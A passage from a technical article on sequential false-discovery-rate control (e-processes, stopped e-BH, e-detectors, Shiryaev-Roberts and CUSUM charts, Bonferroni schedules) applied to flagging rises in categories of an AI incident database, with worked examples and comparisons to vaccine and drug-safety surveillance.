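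E_n = 2^X e^(−4n).

If the rate has not risen, next month's e-value has a mean of at most 1 whatever the earlier counts were, so multiplying the e-process by it cannot raise the expected value. A gambler whose bets are all fair or unfavorable cannot profit on average by choosing when to quit. Similarly, no rule for when to stop testing can raise the e-process's expected value above where it started.

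Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α to at most α. The e-process for an unchanged category therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if monitoring never ends. However, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a boundary designed for a fixed schedule of looks can be more powerful.

Multiplying e-values is safe only if each new one is valid given the past. The conditional e-values for an estimated baseline fail this condition when every month reuses the same baseline year. If that year happened to be quiet, all the later e-values are too high. With a true rate of 4, the product of two such e-values has a mean of 1.28, and the product of six has a mean of about 28.

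Universal inference avoids this. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) uses the method for regression models. The analyst divides the likelihood of the whole record under the alternative by its highest likelihood under any constant rate. Suppose the alternative, chosen in advance, is 4 incidents a month for a year and 8 a month afterwards. If the counts match it exactly, the e-process passes 240 in the sixth month of the rise, compared with the fourth when the baseline is known.

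A long quiet period also delays detection of a later rise. Twelve months with 4 incidents each reduce the e-process to about 0.0000004, and it would then take 14 months with 8 incidents each to reach 240. Methods designed for rises that begin partway through monitoring avoid most of this delay.

### Applying e-BH every month

At the end of each month, the analyst can apply e-BH to the current values of all 24 e-processes. Wang and colleagues call this the stopped e-BH procedure. The thresholds are again 240 to flag one category, 120 each to flag two and 80 each to flag three. In the table, the other 22 categories have weak evidence throughout.

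| Month | Scams: incidents | Scams: e-process | Legal filings: incidents | Legal filings: e-process | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.7 | 8 | 4.7 | None |
| 2 | 8 | 22.0 | 7 | 11.0 | None |
| 3 | 9 | 206 | 8 | 51.5 | None |
| 4 | 7 | 483 | 7 | 121 | Both |
| 5 | 3 | 70.8 | 6 | 142 | None |

The procedure guarantees a StopFDR of at most 0.1, so the analyst may use the list itself to decide when to stop, for example by publishing as soon as it has three flags. The guarantee holds because the 24 current values are e-values whenever the analyst stops, and e-BH allows any dependence among them.

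Wang and colleagues also prove a converse, that any rule controlling the FDR at every stopping time is equivalent to e-BH with some set of compound e-processes. For compound e-processes, only the sum of the expected values over unchanged hypotheses is bounded.

The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure has no such guarantee. De Heide constructs two running p-values that are independent on every fixed date and valid at every stopping time. An analyst who applies BH to them and stops at the first flag has an FDR of 0.102 at a target of 0.1. The excess is tiny, but it shows that independence on each date does not ensure that BH controls the FDR when the data determine when the analyst stops.

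### When other categories reveal what comes next

The guarantee for stopped e-BH holds only if each e-process is valid for stopping rules that use every category's history, since the decision to publish depends on all 24 categories. This condition is easy to miss because an analyst usually builds each e-process from one category's history, and it is valid for stopping rules that use that history. Wang and colleagues call an e-process local if it is valid only for those rules, and global if it is valid for rules that use every category's history.

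Their counterexample uses a fair coin. The e-process starts at 1, and each toss multiplies it by 1.5 for heads or 0.5 for tails. A second data stream shows each toss one round early. After the first round, the analyst stops if the next toss will be tails and continues one more round if it will be heads. The four equally likely final values are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5. They average 1.25, above the limit of 1 for an e-value's expected value.

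Something similar could happen with incidents. Suppose articles about a new voice-cloning tool enter the database as privacy harms, and scams committed with it enter a month later. Scam counts by themselves still follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 and are independent from month to month. But we could tell from this month's privacy entries whether next month will bring at least six scams, enough for the scam e-value to exceed 1.

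An analyst about to publish might reasonably hold the list back for a month if more scams seem likely. The chance of five or fewer scams next month is 0.785, in which case the analyst publishes now and the e-process keeps its value. Months with six or more scams contribute 0.809 to the mean of the monthly e-value, so the scam e-process has a mean of 0.785 + 0.809, or 1.59, at publication. If the analyst keeps waiting until the privacy entries suggest a quiet month, the mean is 4.1.

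Stopping on extra information can also inflate the evidence within a single category. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) simulated a sequence of independent zeros and ones. They calculated an e-process from a summary of the data but stopped when the raw data contained five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the e-process averaged 1.39 at that point, although the null hypothesis was true. An analyst who calculates evidence from monthly counts but decides when to publish after reading the reports could make the same mistake.

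The FDR of stopped e-BH is still at most 0.378 in the running example. Ville's inequality covers the whole path of the e-process, so it holds no matter who chooses when to stop or what information they use. The inverse of each stopped value is therefore still a valid p-value, and stopped e-BH becomes BH applied to dependent p-values, which gives this bound.

### Whether an incident database meets the condition

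If the categories are fully independent, every local e-process is also global, but Wang and colleagues show that a much weaker condition is enough. Let **Y**_n be the counts for all categories in month *n*, and let X_n be background information for that month, such as how many people used the relevant systems. The condition requires **Y**_n to be independent, given X_n, of all earlier counts and background information.

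The counts within a month may depend on one another in any way, and the background information may depend on the past. Under this condition, the product of monthly e-values that are valid given X_n is a global e-process. An analyst can look at next month's background information before deciding whether to stop.

Editors' limited time and misclassified incidents make categories dependent within a month, but this causes no problem here. Dependence between months is harder to rule out, because a cluster in one category can lead editors to search for related cases, and a lawsuit can bring new entries in other categories months after the first report.

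Wang and colleagues think that most reasonable applications meet their condition, and they associate failures with asynchronous data or with effects that precede their causes. That seems too optimistic for incident data. In the voice-cloning example, no effect precedes its cause, but the condition still fails because one category is a leading indicator for another.

The analyst can repair some of these failures by adding background information. If editors record which subjects they are searching, the analyst might expect 6 scams instead of 4 in a month with a search. The e-value for a doubled rate is then 2^x e^(−6), and 11 incidents give 5.1 instead of 37.5. But this only helps when the analyst knows about a link between categories and can estimate it.

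### Why a flag can disappear

In the table, both flags disappear in month 5. Scams had only three incidents, which reduced its e-process from 483 to 70.8. Legal filings lost its flag even though its e-process grew from 121 to 142, because its threshold rose from 120 to 240 once scams no longer exceeded 120.

This is awkward because the hypothesis concerns the whole period. If the scam rate was above 4 in the spring, a quiet month in the summer does not change that. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that researchers should never have to regret collecting more data, so they want a procedure to use each e-process's highest value so far.

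With a single hypothesis, Ville's inequality lets a researcher use the highest past value of the e-process to reject the hypothesis, even if the e-process has since fallen. With several hypotheses, e-BH needs a limit on the expected value, but the highest past value can have an infinite mean even when the null hypothesis is true.

Tavyrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem using two true null hypotheses. With probability 1 − 2α, both e-processes start at zero and stay there. Otherwise, both start at 1/(2α), and each step has three equally likely outcomes: both values halve, the first doubles while the second halves, or the second doubles while the first halves. Each value is multiplied by (2 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 1 on average, so both are valid e-processes.

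With two hypotheses, e-BH raises a flag if either e-value reaches 2/α or both reach 1/α. The e-processes tend to rise at different times, so they seldom reach 1/α together. Using the highest past values lets the analyst combine peaks from different dates. In a million simulated runs, the FDR was about 1.08α, or 0.108 for a target of 0.1.

An excess of 8% in an artificial example is not alarming. In the same researchers' simulation of 200 correlated hypotheses, applying e-BH to the highest past values kept the FDR below the target. This procedure controls the FDR if the e-processes are independent, because it is then BH applied to independent p-values. But under arbitrary dependence, the only general limit on the FDR for 24 categories is again 0.378.

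### Adjusters and their cost

An adjuster is an increasing function A that turns the highest past value of an e-process back into an e-process. It has to satisfy

∫₁^∞ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the highest value ever reaches *x* is at most 1/x. In the worst case its probability density is 1/x², and the integral is then the mean of the adjusted value. Tavyrikov and colleagues use two adjusters:

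A₁(x) = (x − 1 − log x) / log² x and A₂(x) = √x − 1.

The e-BH procedure with adjusted values provably controls the FDR under arbitrary dependence. Because an adjusted value never falls, a flagged category stays flagged, and de Heide shows that the SupFDR is then also at most α.

Adjusters also solve the problem of shared information. Choe and Ramdas prove that if an e-process is valid for its own history, its adjusted highest value is valid for stopping rules that use any additional information. They also show that adjusters are, in a formal sense, necessary for a method that must work for every e-process. An analyst who suspects that some categories predict others can therefore adjust all 24 e-processes and use e-BH as before.

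In the running example, adjustment sharply lowers the scam e-process's peak, from 483 to 12.5 under A₁ and to 21.0 under A₂. To reach 240 after adjustment, an e-process must first reach about 24,500 under A₁ or 58,000 under A₂. At a steady 8 incidents a month, that takes seven or eight months instead of four. Tavyrikov and colleagues also found an appreciable loss of power in their simulation and call it an important drawback.

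If the e-processes are already global, there is a way to make flags last that sacrifices less. The guarantee for e-BH still holds when each e-process has its own stopping time, so the analyst can stop updating a category as soon as it receives a flag. In the table, scams would stay at 483 and legal filings at 121, and both would keep their flags whatever happened later. The list's FDR at any stopping time would still be at most 0.1. However, the analyst could not use earlier peaks that did not produce a flag. If month 4 had been quiet, the value of 206 that scams reached in month 3 would not have counted toward a flag.

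### Adding categories while the old ones continue

Adding a category raises the e-BH thresholds because they depend on the number of hypotheses. With 25 categories instead of 24, a single flag requires an e-value of 250 instead of 240, so adding an empty category could remove an existing flag.

de Heide gives an example with a target of 0.2, where the combined evidence must be at least 5. One hypothesis has an e-process of 9, and two new ones start at the neutral value of 1. The average falls from 9 to 5 when the first new hypothesis joins and to 3.7 when the second does. The flag disappears although nobody has collected any data on the new hypotheses.

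Fixed weights prevent this. If the three hypotheses have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the combined evidence is 1 + (9 − 1)/2 = 5 no matter how many have arrived. An analyst with 24 categories could give each a weight of 1/32 and keep the remaining quarter of the weight for categories added later. Flagging only one category would then require evidence of 320 instead of 240.

The weights must come from one list whose sum is at most 1, and de Heide proves that no better arrangement exists for a broad class of methods that allow arbitrary dependence. A method in this class cannot treat an unlimited number of categories equally, because every weight would have to be zero. The theory assumes that the dates when hypotheses arrive are fixed in advance. But editors tend to create a category because of incidents they have just seen, so its e-process must start with later incidents.

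### Continuous surveillance of vaccines and drugs

Medical researchers have long tested the same hypothesis repeatedly as data accumulate. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, began near real-time surveillance in 2004 and uses health records to check the safety of new vaccines every week.

Their usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test. If the analysts expected μ adverse events so far, given the number of people vaccinated, and *c* occurred, with *c* above μ, the test statistic is

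LLR = μ − c + c log(c/μ).

The test statistic is the logarithm of the fitted likelihood ratio, which is not an e-value. The analysts therefore choose a maximum length of surveillance in advance and calculate the exact critical value that keeps the chance of a false signal over the whole period at 5%.

*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* gives critical values for many designs. It recommends waiting for at least four events before allowing a signal, because very early signals use up error probability that is more useful later. For example, if the risk has doubled and surveillance lasts until 20 events would normally have occurred, requiring six events instead of one raises the power from 92.1% to 94.8%. It also shortens the average time to a signal from 6.96 to 6.57 expected events.

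For the data in the table, the test's critical value is 3.46, given a minimum of four events and a limit of 50 expected events (about a year). After three months, the legal filings category has 23 incidents, compared with an expected 12. The test statistic is then 3.96, which is above the critical value, so the test signals a month before stopped e-BH does.

But that comparison covers only one category. If the analyst ran this test on all 24 categories and nothing had changed, they would expect up to 1.2 false signals a year. Exact critical values correct for repeated looks at one category, but not for the number of categories tested.

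### Sequential FDR control for drug-safety databases

Hankin and Bartroff (2024), in *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence*, correct for both. They consider *J* streams of data, such as reports about *J* drugs, which may depend on one another in any way. For each stream they calculate the log-likelihood ratio of an alternative rate to a null rate. In the running example this is *X* log 2 − 4*n*, the logarithm of the e-process.

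Each stream has *J* upper boundaries for flagging it and *J* lower boundaries for accepting its null hypothesis. Hankin and Bartroff set the boundaries from two increasing lists of error probabilities, α₁ to α_J and β₁ to β_J. An unchanged stream must have at most probability α_k of reaching the *k*th upper boundary before the strictest lower one. A conservative choice for that upper boundary is log(1/α_k). Hankin and Bartroff recommend Wald's closer approximation, corrected for how far the statistic overshoots the boundary.

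The procedure works in stages:

1. Collect data on all active streams until at least one crosses the strictest boundary still in use.
2. If it is an upper boundary, compare the highest statistic with that boundary, the next highest with the next boundary, and so on. Flag streams until one fails.
3. If it is a lower boundary, accept null hypotheses in the same way, starting from the lowest statistic.
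4. Stop collecting data on the streams that have a decision, and continue with the rest.

This step-down procedure starts from the strongest evidence and stops at the first failure. BH is a step-up procedure, so it can continue past a failure. Step-down procedures flag less, but dependence also inflates their error less.

To find the worst case, Hankin and Bartroff treat the dependence between streams as an optimisation problem and look for the pattern that maximises the FDR. With *m* unchanged streams and α₀ = 0, the FDR is at most

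D(m) = m [ Σ_{j=1}^{J−m+1} (α_j − α_{j−1})/j + (J − m) Σ_{j=J−m+2}^{J} (α_j − α_{j−1})/(j(j − 1)) ].

The analyst does not know *m*, so the general bound is the largest value of D(m). For 24 categories and the BH levels α_j = 0.1*j*/24, this is 0.243, when 19 categories are unchanged. Dividing every level by 2.43 therefore guarantees an FDR of at most 0.1. For BH, the bound corresponding to 0.243 is 0.378. The same theorem, applied to the lower boundaries, limits the false nondiscovery rate (FNR), the expected share of real rises among the accepted hypotheses.

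A second theorem bounds the positive FDR (pFDR), the expected proportion of flags that are false given at least one flag. The bound is the largest D(m) divided by a lower limit on the probability of raising any flag. It is hard to use for incident monitoring because the pFDR is 1 if no category has changed, so the analyst must have reason to believe that some rises are real and likely to produce flags.

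Both theorems have versions with a maximum length and no lower boundaries. These versions suit an incident database better, because an analyst would not want to stop watching a category just because it has looked normal so far.

With the conservative boundaries, the first flag among 24 categories requires a likelihood ratio of 584, compared with 240 for stopped e-BH. But the guarantee with these boundaries depends only on each stream's probability of crossing its boundaries, so it still holds when reports in one category predict reports in another. Flags are also permanent. If monitoring has a maximum length, the analyst could use the vaccine statistic with exact critical values, which are less strict than the conservative ones.

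Hankin and Bartroff tested the version with both kinds of boundary on 10 simulated streams with negative correlations, at targets of 0.25 for the FDR and 0.15 for the FNR. For Poisson data with a null rate of 1.5 and an alternative of 2, it needed 32 to 42 observations per stream on average, while a fixed-sample BH test with the same FNR needed 73 to 99. Across all their settings, it needed roughly 45% to 65% fewer observations than the fixed-sample test. The highest FDR was 0.17, when every null hypothesis was true.

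They then looked for drugs with unusually many reports of amnesia in the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors in the United Kingdom report suspected side effects. Because the regulator did not release the dates of individual reports, they simulated yearly reports from each drug's actual average rate, after adding one amnesia report and one non-amnesia report to every drug. To make the correlations realistic, they used a language model trained on biomedical articles to group related drugs.

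For each of the 1,800 drugs with the most reports, the null hypothesis was that amnesia's share of the drug's reports was no higher than the median for all drugs. The alternative was a share at or above the 90th percentile. The targets were 0.05 for the FDR and 0.15 for the FNR.

The procedure accepted the null hypothesis for bupropion and clozapine after one simulated year. It raised its first flag after 7 years, for the sleeping pill zopiclone, then flagged simvastatin after 9 and zolpidem, another sleeping pill, after 13. The fifteenth flag came after 44 years. Part of the delay comes from the number of drugs, because the first flag among 1,800 at a target of 0.05 requires a likelihood ratio of about 36,000, even before the correction for dependence.

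Some of the flagged drugs have known links to amnesia, which is encouraging. But Hankin and Bartroff report only one run because the simulation needed so much computing, and one run cannot show how often the flags would be false. The simulated rates also stay constant from the first year, so the simulation does not show how quickly the procedure would flag a drug whose reports began to rise later.

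## Detecting a rise that begins at an unknown date

Many of the harms an analyst most wants to catch begin after monitoring has started. An e-process is slow to detect them because it shrinks during the months before the rise. In the running example, three years with 4 incidents a month reduce it to about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. It then takes 33 months with 8 incidents each to reach the threshold of 240 for a single flag. It would have taken four months if the rise had started when monitoring began.

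### Restarting the evidence each month

The remedy is to treat every month as a possible start of the rise. Let L_t be the e-value for month *t*, which is 2^x e^(−4) for *x* incidents. The product of these e-values from month *j* to the present measures the evidence for a rise that began in month *j*. The Shiryaev-Roberts (SR) statistic adds up these products over all starting months, and the CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic keeps the largest. Both start at M_0 = 0, and the analyst can update them from last month's value:

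SR: M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) L_t

CUSUM: M_t = max(M_{t−1}, 1) L_t

The table shows what happens when incidents rise to 8 a month after three years at 4 a month. In the quiet years, SR settles at about 0.41 and CUSUM at 0.29.

| Month of the rise | e-process | CUSUM | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 103 | 172 |
| 6 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10,626 | 17,910 |

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-detector as a nonnegative process M that, if nothing has changed, satisfies

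E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

at every stopping time τ. An e-process corresponds to a single $1 stake in a fair game. SR adds another $1 stake every month, so its expected value after *t* months is at most *t*. CUSUM is never larger than SR, so it is an e-detector too.

Suppose the analyst raises an alarm at the time T when M first reaches a threshold *b*. Then M_T ≥ *b*, so the definition gives E[T] ≥ E[M_T] ≥ *b*. E[T] is the average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. A threshold of 600 therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 600 months, or 50 years, for one category. At the same threshold, SR never raises an alarm later than CUSUM, so Shin and colleagues recommend SR when the analyst cannot calculate a tighter threshold for CUSUM. They also show that an average of e-detectors is an e-detector, so the analyst can hedge between several alternatives, as with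 e-values.

A long ARL does not by itself make an early false alarm unlikely. A monitor that raises an alarm in the first month half the time and otherwise waits until month 1,199 also has an ARL of 600. In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) proves that e-detectors rule this out, because their chance of a false alarm by month *t* is at most *t*/*b*. When *b* = 600, this limit is 1/600 for the first month and 10% for the first five years.

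### The conflict between a finite ARL and FDR control

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no monitor with a finite ARL can keep the FDR below 1 at every stopping time:

1. Suppose no category ever changes. A waiting time with a finite mean is finite with probability 1, so the monitor is certain to flag something eventually.
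2. Every flag is false, so the false discovery proportion at that first alarm is 1.
3. An analyst who reports at the first alarm therefore has an FDR of 1.

Raising the threshold only postpones the false report. The stopped e-BH procedure avoids the conflict because its ARL is infinite. At an FDR target of 0.1, it has at least a 90% chance of never raising a flag if nothing changes. But Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that methods that keep the FDR low indefinitely have used thresholds that rise over time, which can make them slow to detect late changes.

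Controlling the FDR at each fixed month still lets false flags accumulate, as separate monthly runs of BH do. If each month has an independent 10% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one in 60 months is 99.8%. If nothing has changed, an analyst who waits for the first flag will report a false one.

The method in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) behaves much like this. It runs a CUSUM chart on each stream of data without resetting it after a signal, caps the charts so that it can also detect when a stream returns to normal, and controls the FDR at each point in time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated this method on 100 unchanged streams with a target of 0.05. The FDR was close to the target at steps 100, 200 and 400 (0.051, 0.054 and 0.047), but it was 0.906 when they stopped at the first flag.

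### Error over patience and e-d-BH

Dandapanthula and Ramdas respond by letting the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. They define error over patience (EOP) as the largest value of

FDR at τ / E[τ]

over all possible dates of change and all stopping times τ with a finite mean. If the EOP is at most α, the FDR is at most α times the expected number of months before the report. An analyst with an error budget of 0.1 and an expected 60 months of monitoring sets α = 0.1/60 = 1/600.

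Their procedure, e-d-BH, applies the e-BH rule to one e-detector per category. With K categories, flagging *r* of them requires each to have

M ≥ K / (αr).

With 24 categories and α = 1/600, flagging one category requires a value of at least 24 × 600 = 14,400. Flagging two requires at least 7,200 in each, and flagging three requires at least 4,800 in each. In the table above, SR passes 14,400 in the sixth month of the rise, when CUSUM is still at 10,626.

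The proof follows the one for e-LOND, except that the mean of each unchanged category's e-detector is at most E[τ], instead of at most 1 as for an e-value. The bound on the FDR therefore becomes αE[τ].

The full bound is tighter because it counts each category only for the months before its rise. If half the categories rise after two years and the analyst reports at month 60, the bound is (12 × 60 + 12 × 24)/14,400, or 0.07.

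The categories may depend on one another, but each e-detector must remain valid for stopping rules that use information from all categories. Wang and colleagues need the same condition for stopped e-BH.

The guarantee also covers only the categories flagged at the time of the report. As with stopped e-BH, the analyst can make flags last by ceasing to update each category once it is flagged, because the e-detector's bound holds at each category's own stopping time.

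### A database with no planned end

In the running example, the bound on the FDR rises by 1/600 with each expected month of monitoring. It is 0.1 after five years and 0.2 after ten, and after 50 years it reaches 1 and no longer limits the FDR. The analyst therefore needs a plan for when to report, even if the database has no planned end. Reporting at the first flag or at month 60, whichever comes first, keeps the FDR at or below 0.1. Waiting for the first flag, however long it takes, could leave the FDR without a useful bound, because the expected wait could be 600 months or more.

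For a 20-year plan, α is 1/2,400 and the threshold for one flag is 57,600. In the example, SR reaches that threshold in the seventh month of the rise, only one month later than with the five-year plan, because the evidence grows almost fivefold each month.

### Comparison with existing methods

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams over 400 steps, with an error budget of 0.05, and stopped each method at its first report. In one setting no stream changed, and in another the mean of 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation at step 101. Two of the methods, MD-FDR and posterior LFDR, are Bayesian and assume a probability distribution for the date of change.

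| Method | FDR, no changes | FDR, 50 changes | Average true flags, 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 0.027 | 0.003 | 2.05 |
| Gandy and Lau | 0.906 | 0.620 | 1.18 |
| Gandy and Lau, target divided by 400 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 1.75 |
| MD-FDR | 0.029 | 0.009 | 2.01 |
| Posterior LFDR | 0.949 | 0.695 | 0.40 |

Dividing Gandy and Lau's target by the number of steps makes their method safe at any stopping time up to step 400, but the method then reported the rise about 9 steps later than e-d-BH. MD-FDR did about as well as e-d-BH here, but it was slower when the change came at step 251 because its assumed distribution gives late changes lower probability.

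When the dates of change did follow the assumed distribution, posterior LFDR had an FDR of 0.038 and reported an average of 26 steps after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH. The advantage is large, but an analyst watching for new AI harms is unlikely to know how their starting dates are distributed.

Adjusting for the number of categories also matters. In a separate simulation with no changes, 100 SR charts with thresholds adjusted only for the length of monitoring had a 97% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 3% for e-d-BH.

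Another experiment used Poisson counts, which are closer to incident data. The mean of each count depended on the previous count, and a change multiplied that mean by 1.75. When there were no changes, e-d-BH had a stream flagged at step 200 in at most one of 1,500 runs. But even 100 steps after a change, it still missed many rises in the low-count streams, which averaged about one event every seven steps. It would probably miss rises in the smallest harm categories too. The simulation also gave the method the exact model for unchanged counts, which an analyst of incident data would have to estimate.

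### When categories enter and leave

The method so far assumes a fixed set of categories, but editors add, merge and retire them. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) shows how to control the FDR at each fixed time even as the set of monitored streams changes. Its basic method, SHEREF, divides each stream's SR statistic by the number of months since monitoring began and applies e-BH to the results. K is now the largest number of streams that may be active at once. A stream's SR statistic stays the same while the stream is inactive.

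This works because the network receives at most K new $1 stakes each month, however many streams come and go. After *t* months, the SR statistics of all unchanged streams have a combined mean of at most K*t*. Dividing each statistic by *t* lowers this bound to K, as e-BH requires.

The choice of active streams may depend on past data but, given the past, must be independent of the new observation. This again rules out counting the incidents that prompted a new category. The analyst must also choose K in advance. With room for 32 categories and a target of 0.1, a single flag in month *t* requires an SR statistic of 320*t*, compared with 240*t* for a fixed set of 24. A category created in month 37 has the same threshold as the others but has had no time to accumulate evidence.

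Lee and colleagues simulated 100 active sensors over 30 steps and replaced each sensor once a method flagged it. At a target FDR of 0.1, SHEREF made 795 detections on average, compared with 648 for an earlier Bayesian method. Its highest FDR at any step was only 0.0125. A boosted version for positively dependent streams made 901 detections with a highest FDR of 0.081. If the analyst also removes categories once they are flagged, the guarantee covers each month's new flags separately, not the accumulated list.

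SHEREF's guarantee also does not cover a report at the first flag, but the FDR there can exceed the target by only a limited amount. When an unchanged category's SR statistic is divided by *t*, month *t* adds at most 1/*t* to the expected value of the result. With a fixed set of categories and a target of 0.1, the FDR at any stopping time in the first 60 months is therefore at most 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/60), or 0.47. In the simulation by Dandapanthula and Ramdas, which had a target of 0.05, the FDR at the first flag was 0.059.

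### A lasting guarantee or quick detection

An analyst who wants the FDR to stay at or below 0.1 at every stopping time can still avoid most of the delay of the plain e-process by restarting the evidence each month with a smaller stake. Dandapanthula and Ramdas suggest a stake of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)) for a rise that begins in month *j*. These stakes sum to 1, so the result is an e-process. But a later start has a smaller stake and therefore needs more evidence. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the starting date, without limit.

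The table shows how many months each method takes to flag a rise from 4 to 8 incidents a month in one category out of a fixed set of 24, for different numbers of quiet months before the rise.

| Method | Guarantee | No quiet months | 36 quiet months | 120 quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain e-process | FDR at most 0.1 at any stopping time | 4 | 33 | 99 |
| Weighted e-process | FDR at most 0.1 at any stopping time | 4 | 8 | 10 |
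| SHEREF | FDR at most 0.1 at each fixed month | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| e-d-BH, α = 1/600 | FDR at most 1/600 per expected month | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Only e-d-BH does not slow down when the rise begins later. It is slowest for an immediate rise because SR starts at zero and has not yet reached its usual level for quiet periods. With monthly data, the weighted e-process takes two months longer than e-d-BH to detect a rise after three quiet years and four months longer after ten. That extra delay seems reasonable in exchange for a lasting guarantee on a public list that anyone may read at any time, while e-d-BH suits internal alerts with a scheduled review.

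Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe one compromise between the two, in which the permitted error grows with the square root of the expected time. If the analyst sets it to 0.1 at 60 months, it reaches 0.2 at 240 months, compared with 0.4 for e-d-BH. After 36 quiet months, this method flags the rise in its seventh month.

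## How many incidents it takes to flag a category

A category that normally receives 4 incidents a month may need 13, or as many as 26, in a single month before an analyst can flag it. The number depends on the procedure, how the analyst divides the error budget, and whether each test starts afresh or builds on earlier months.

### A fresh test every month

Suppose the analyst runs a new test for each category every month with the weights γ_t = 1/(*t*(*t*+1)), and reaches test 288, the last of the first year, without a flag. The weight at that test is 1/83,232. With a target of 0.1, the level is 0.0000012, which r-LOND divides by the harmonic number 6.24 to get 0.00000019. The Poisson p-value is 0.00000025 for 18 incidents and 0.00000005 for 19, so r-LOND requires 19 incidents to flag the category.

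e-LOND requires an e-value of at least 832,320 for the same test. The likelihood ratio for a doubled rate is about 615,000 for 25 incidents and 1.2 million for 26, so it requires 26. Donation e-LOND's small reduction before the first flag leaves the figure at 26. An analyst who had chosen an alternative of four or five times the old rate would need 19, and no other alternative does better. But the fivefold alternative is a poor choice for smaller rises, because it gives a month with 8 incidents an e-value of only 0.04.

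If a category's rate has doubled to 8 a month, the chance of 19 or more incidents in a given month is about 1 in 1,500, and the chance of 26 or more is about 1 in 2.8 million. In practice, neither rule would flag a doubling at the end of the first year.

Much of the problem comes from the weights. The first test receives half of the total weight and requires only 9 incidents, while the last test of the first month requires 15 under r-LOND, only because it comes later. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls this decline in the levels, or alpha-death, the biggest practical problem of FDR control in anomaly detection. Its remedy is a form of decaying memory.

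### Flatter weights

The table shows how many incidents test 288 needs to flag a category under four sets of weights, again assuming no earlier flags. The last column uses the likelihood ratio with the alternative that requires the fewest incidents.

| Weights | Alpha-spending | r-LOND | e-LOND, doubled rate | e-LOND, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*t*(*t*+1)) for test *t* | 17 | 19 | 26 | 19 |
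| Javanmard and Montanari's weights for LORD | 16 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| 1/(*m*(*m*+1)) for month *m*, split equally among 24 categories | 15 | 17 | 21 | 17 |
| Equal for 288 tests | 13 | 15 | 18 | 15 |

Equal weights lower every figure by at least four incidents, at the price of a new budget and a separate list each year.

Alpha-spending, which is the Bonferroni correction when the weights are equal, requires the fewest incidents in every row. Robertson and Wason simulated a case similar to the running example, a medical trial that compares 25 treatments with a shared control group, at a target of 0.1. Bonferroni had more power than the versions of LORD and LOND that allow any dependence, whether 1% or 50% of the treatments worked. For a database with a few dozen categories and few real rises, Bonferroni is probably the best correction for fresh monthly tests, as well as the simplest.

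Equal weights also allow some new categories to be added. Robertson and Wason show that an analyst can change the planned number of tests partway through by spreading the unused weight over the tests that remain. Suppose the analyst goes from 24 categories to 30 after six months. Half of the budget remains for 180 tests, so each has a level of 0.00028. Thirteen incidents have a p-value of 0.00027, so it still takes 13 to flag a category. The decision to expand must not depend on the counts.

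### Why dividing the budget by month is costly

With one e-process per category and equal weights, e-BH makes its first flag when a category's e-process reaches 240. An e-process that tests for a doubled rate reaches this value if the category has had 14 incidents by the end of the first month, 20 by the end of the second, 26 by the end of the third or 31 by the end of the fourth. If the rate doubled when monitoring began, there is a 59% chance of at least 31 incidents in four months. The Bonferroni test, which needs 13 incidents in a single month, has a 23% chance of flagging the category in the same four months.

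Monthly tests lose power because they split the budget among 288 hypotheses instead of 24 and discard the evidence from earlier months. The split has the smaller effect. If the analyst kept multiplying the evidence but raised the threshold twelvefold, to 2,880, a steady 8 incidents a month would pass it in the sixth month instead of the fourth. Discarding the evidence is worse, because then no number of months with 8 incidents would lead to a flag.

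The e-detector has the same threshold of 2,880 if the analyst plans to report within 12 months. With 8 incidents a month from the start, the Shiryaev-Roberts (SR) statistic reaches 2,879 in the fifth month, just short of the threshold, so the e-detector flags the category in the sixth. If the rise follows some quiet months, it flags the category in the fifth month of the rise, a month sooner than under the five-year plan.

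Fresh tests suit an analyst who is looking for sudden large spikes. Quiet years don't make them slower to flag a category, as they do with a plain e-process, and each flag refers to a particular month.

### Longer periods and broader categories

An analyst who prefers fresh tests can run fewer of them. The next table compares three schedules, each with a Bonferroni correction that divides 0.1 equally among the year's tests. The last two columns give the chance of at least one correct flag within a quarter, assuming rates double for the whole quarter and counts are independent.

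| Schedule | Tests a year | Expected incidents per test | Incidents required | One category doubles | Four categories in one group double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 categories, monthly | 288 | 4 | 13 | 18% | 55% |
| 24 categories, quarterly | 96 | 12 | 25 | 45% | 91% |
| 6 groups of four, monthly | 72 | 16 | 30 | 6% | 96% |

Quarterly tests are much better than monthly ones at detecting a lasting rise, mainly because they pool three months of evidence. They are worse at detecting short spikes. If a category has 13 incidents in one month and 4 in each of the other two, the monthly test would flag it, but the quarterly total of 21 is too low to flag. A rise that begins in the last month of a quarter is also harder to detect with a quarterly test.

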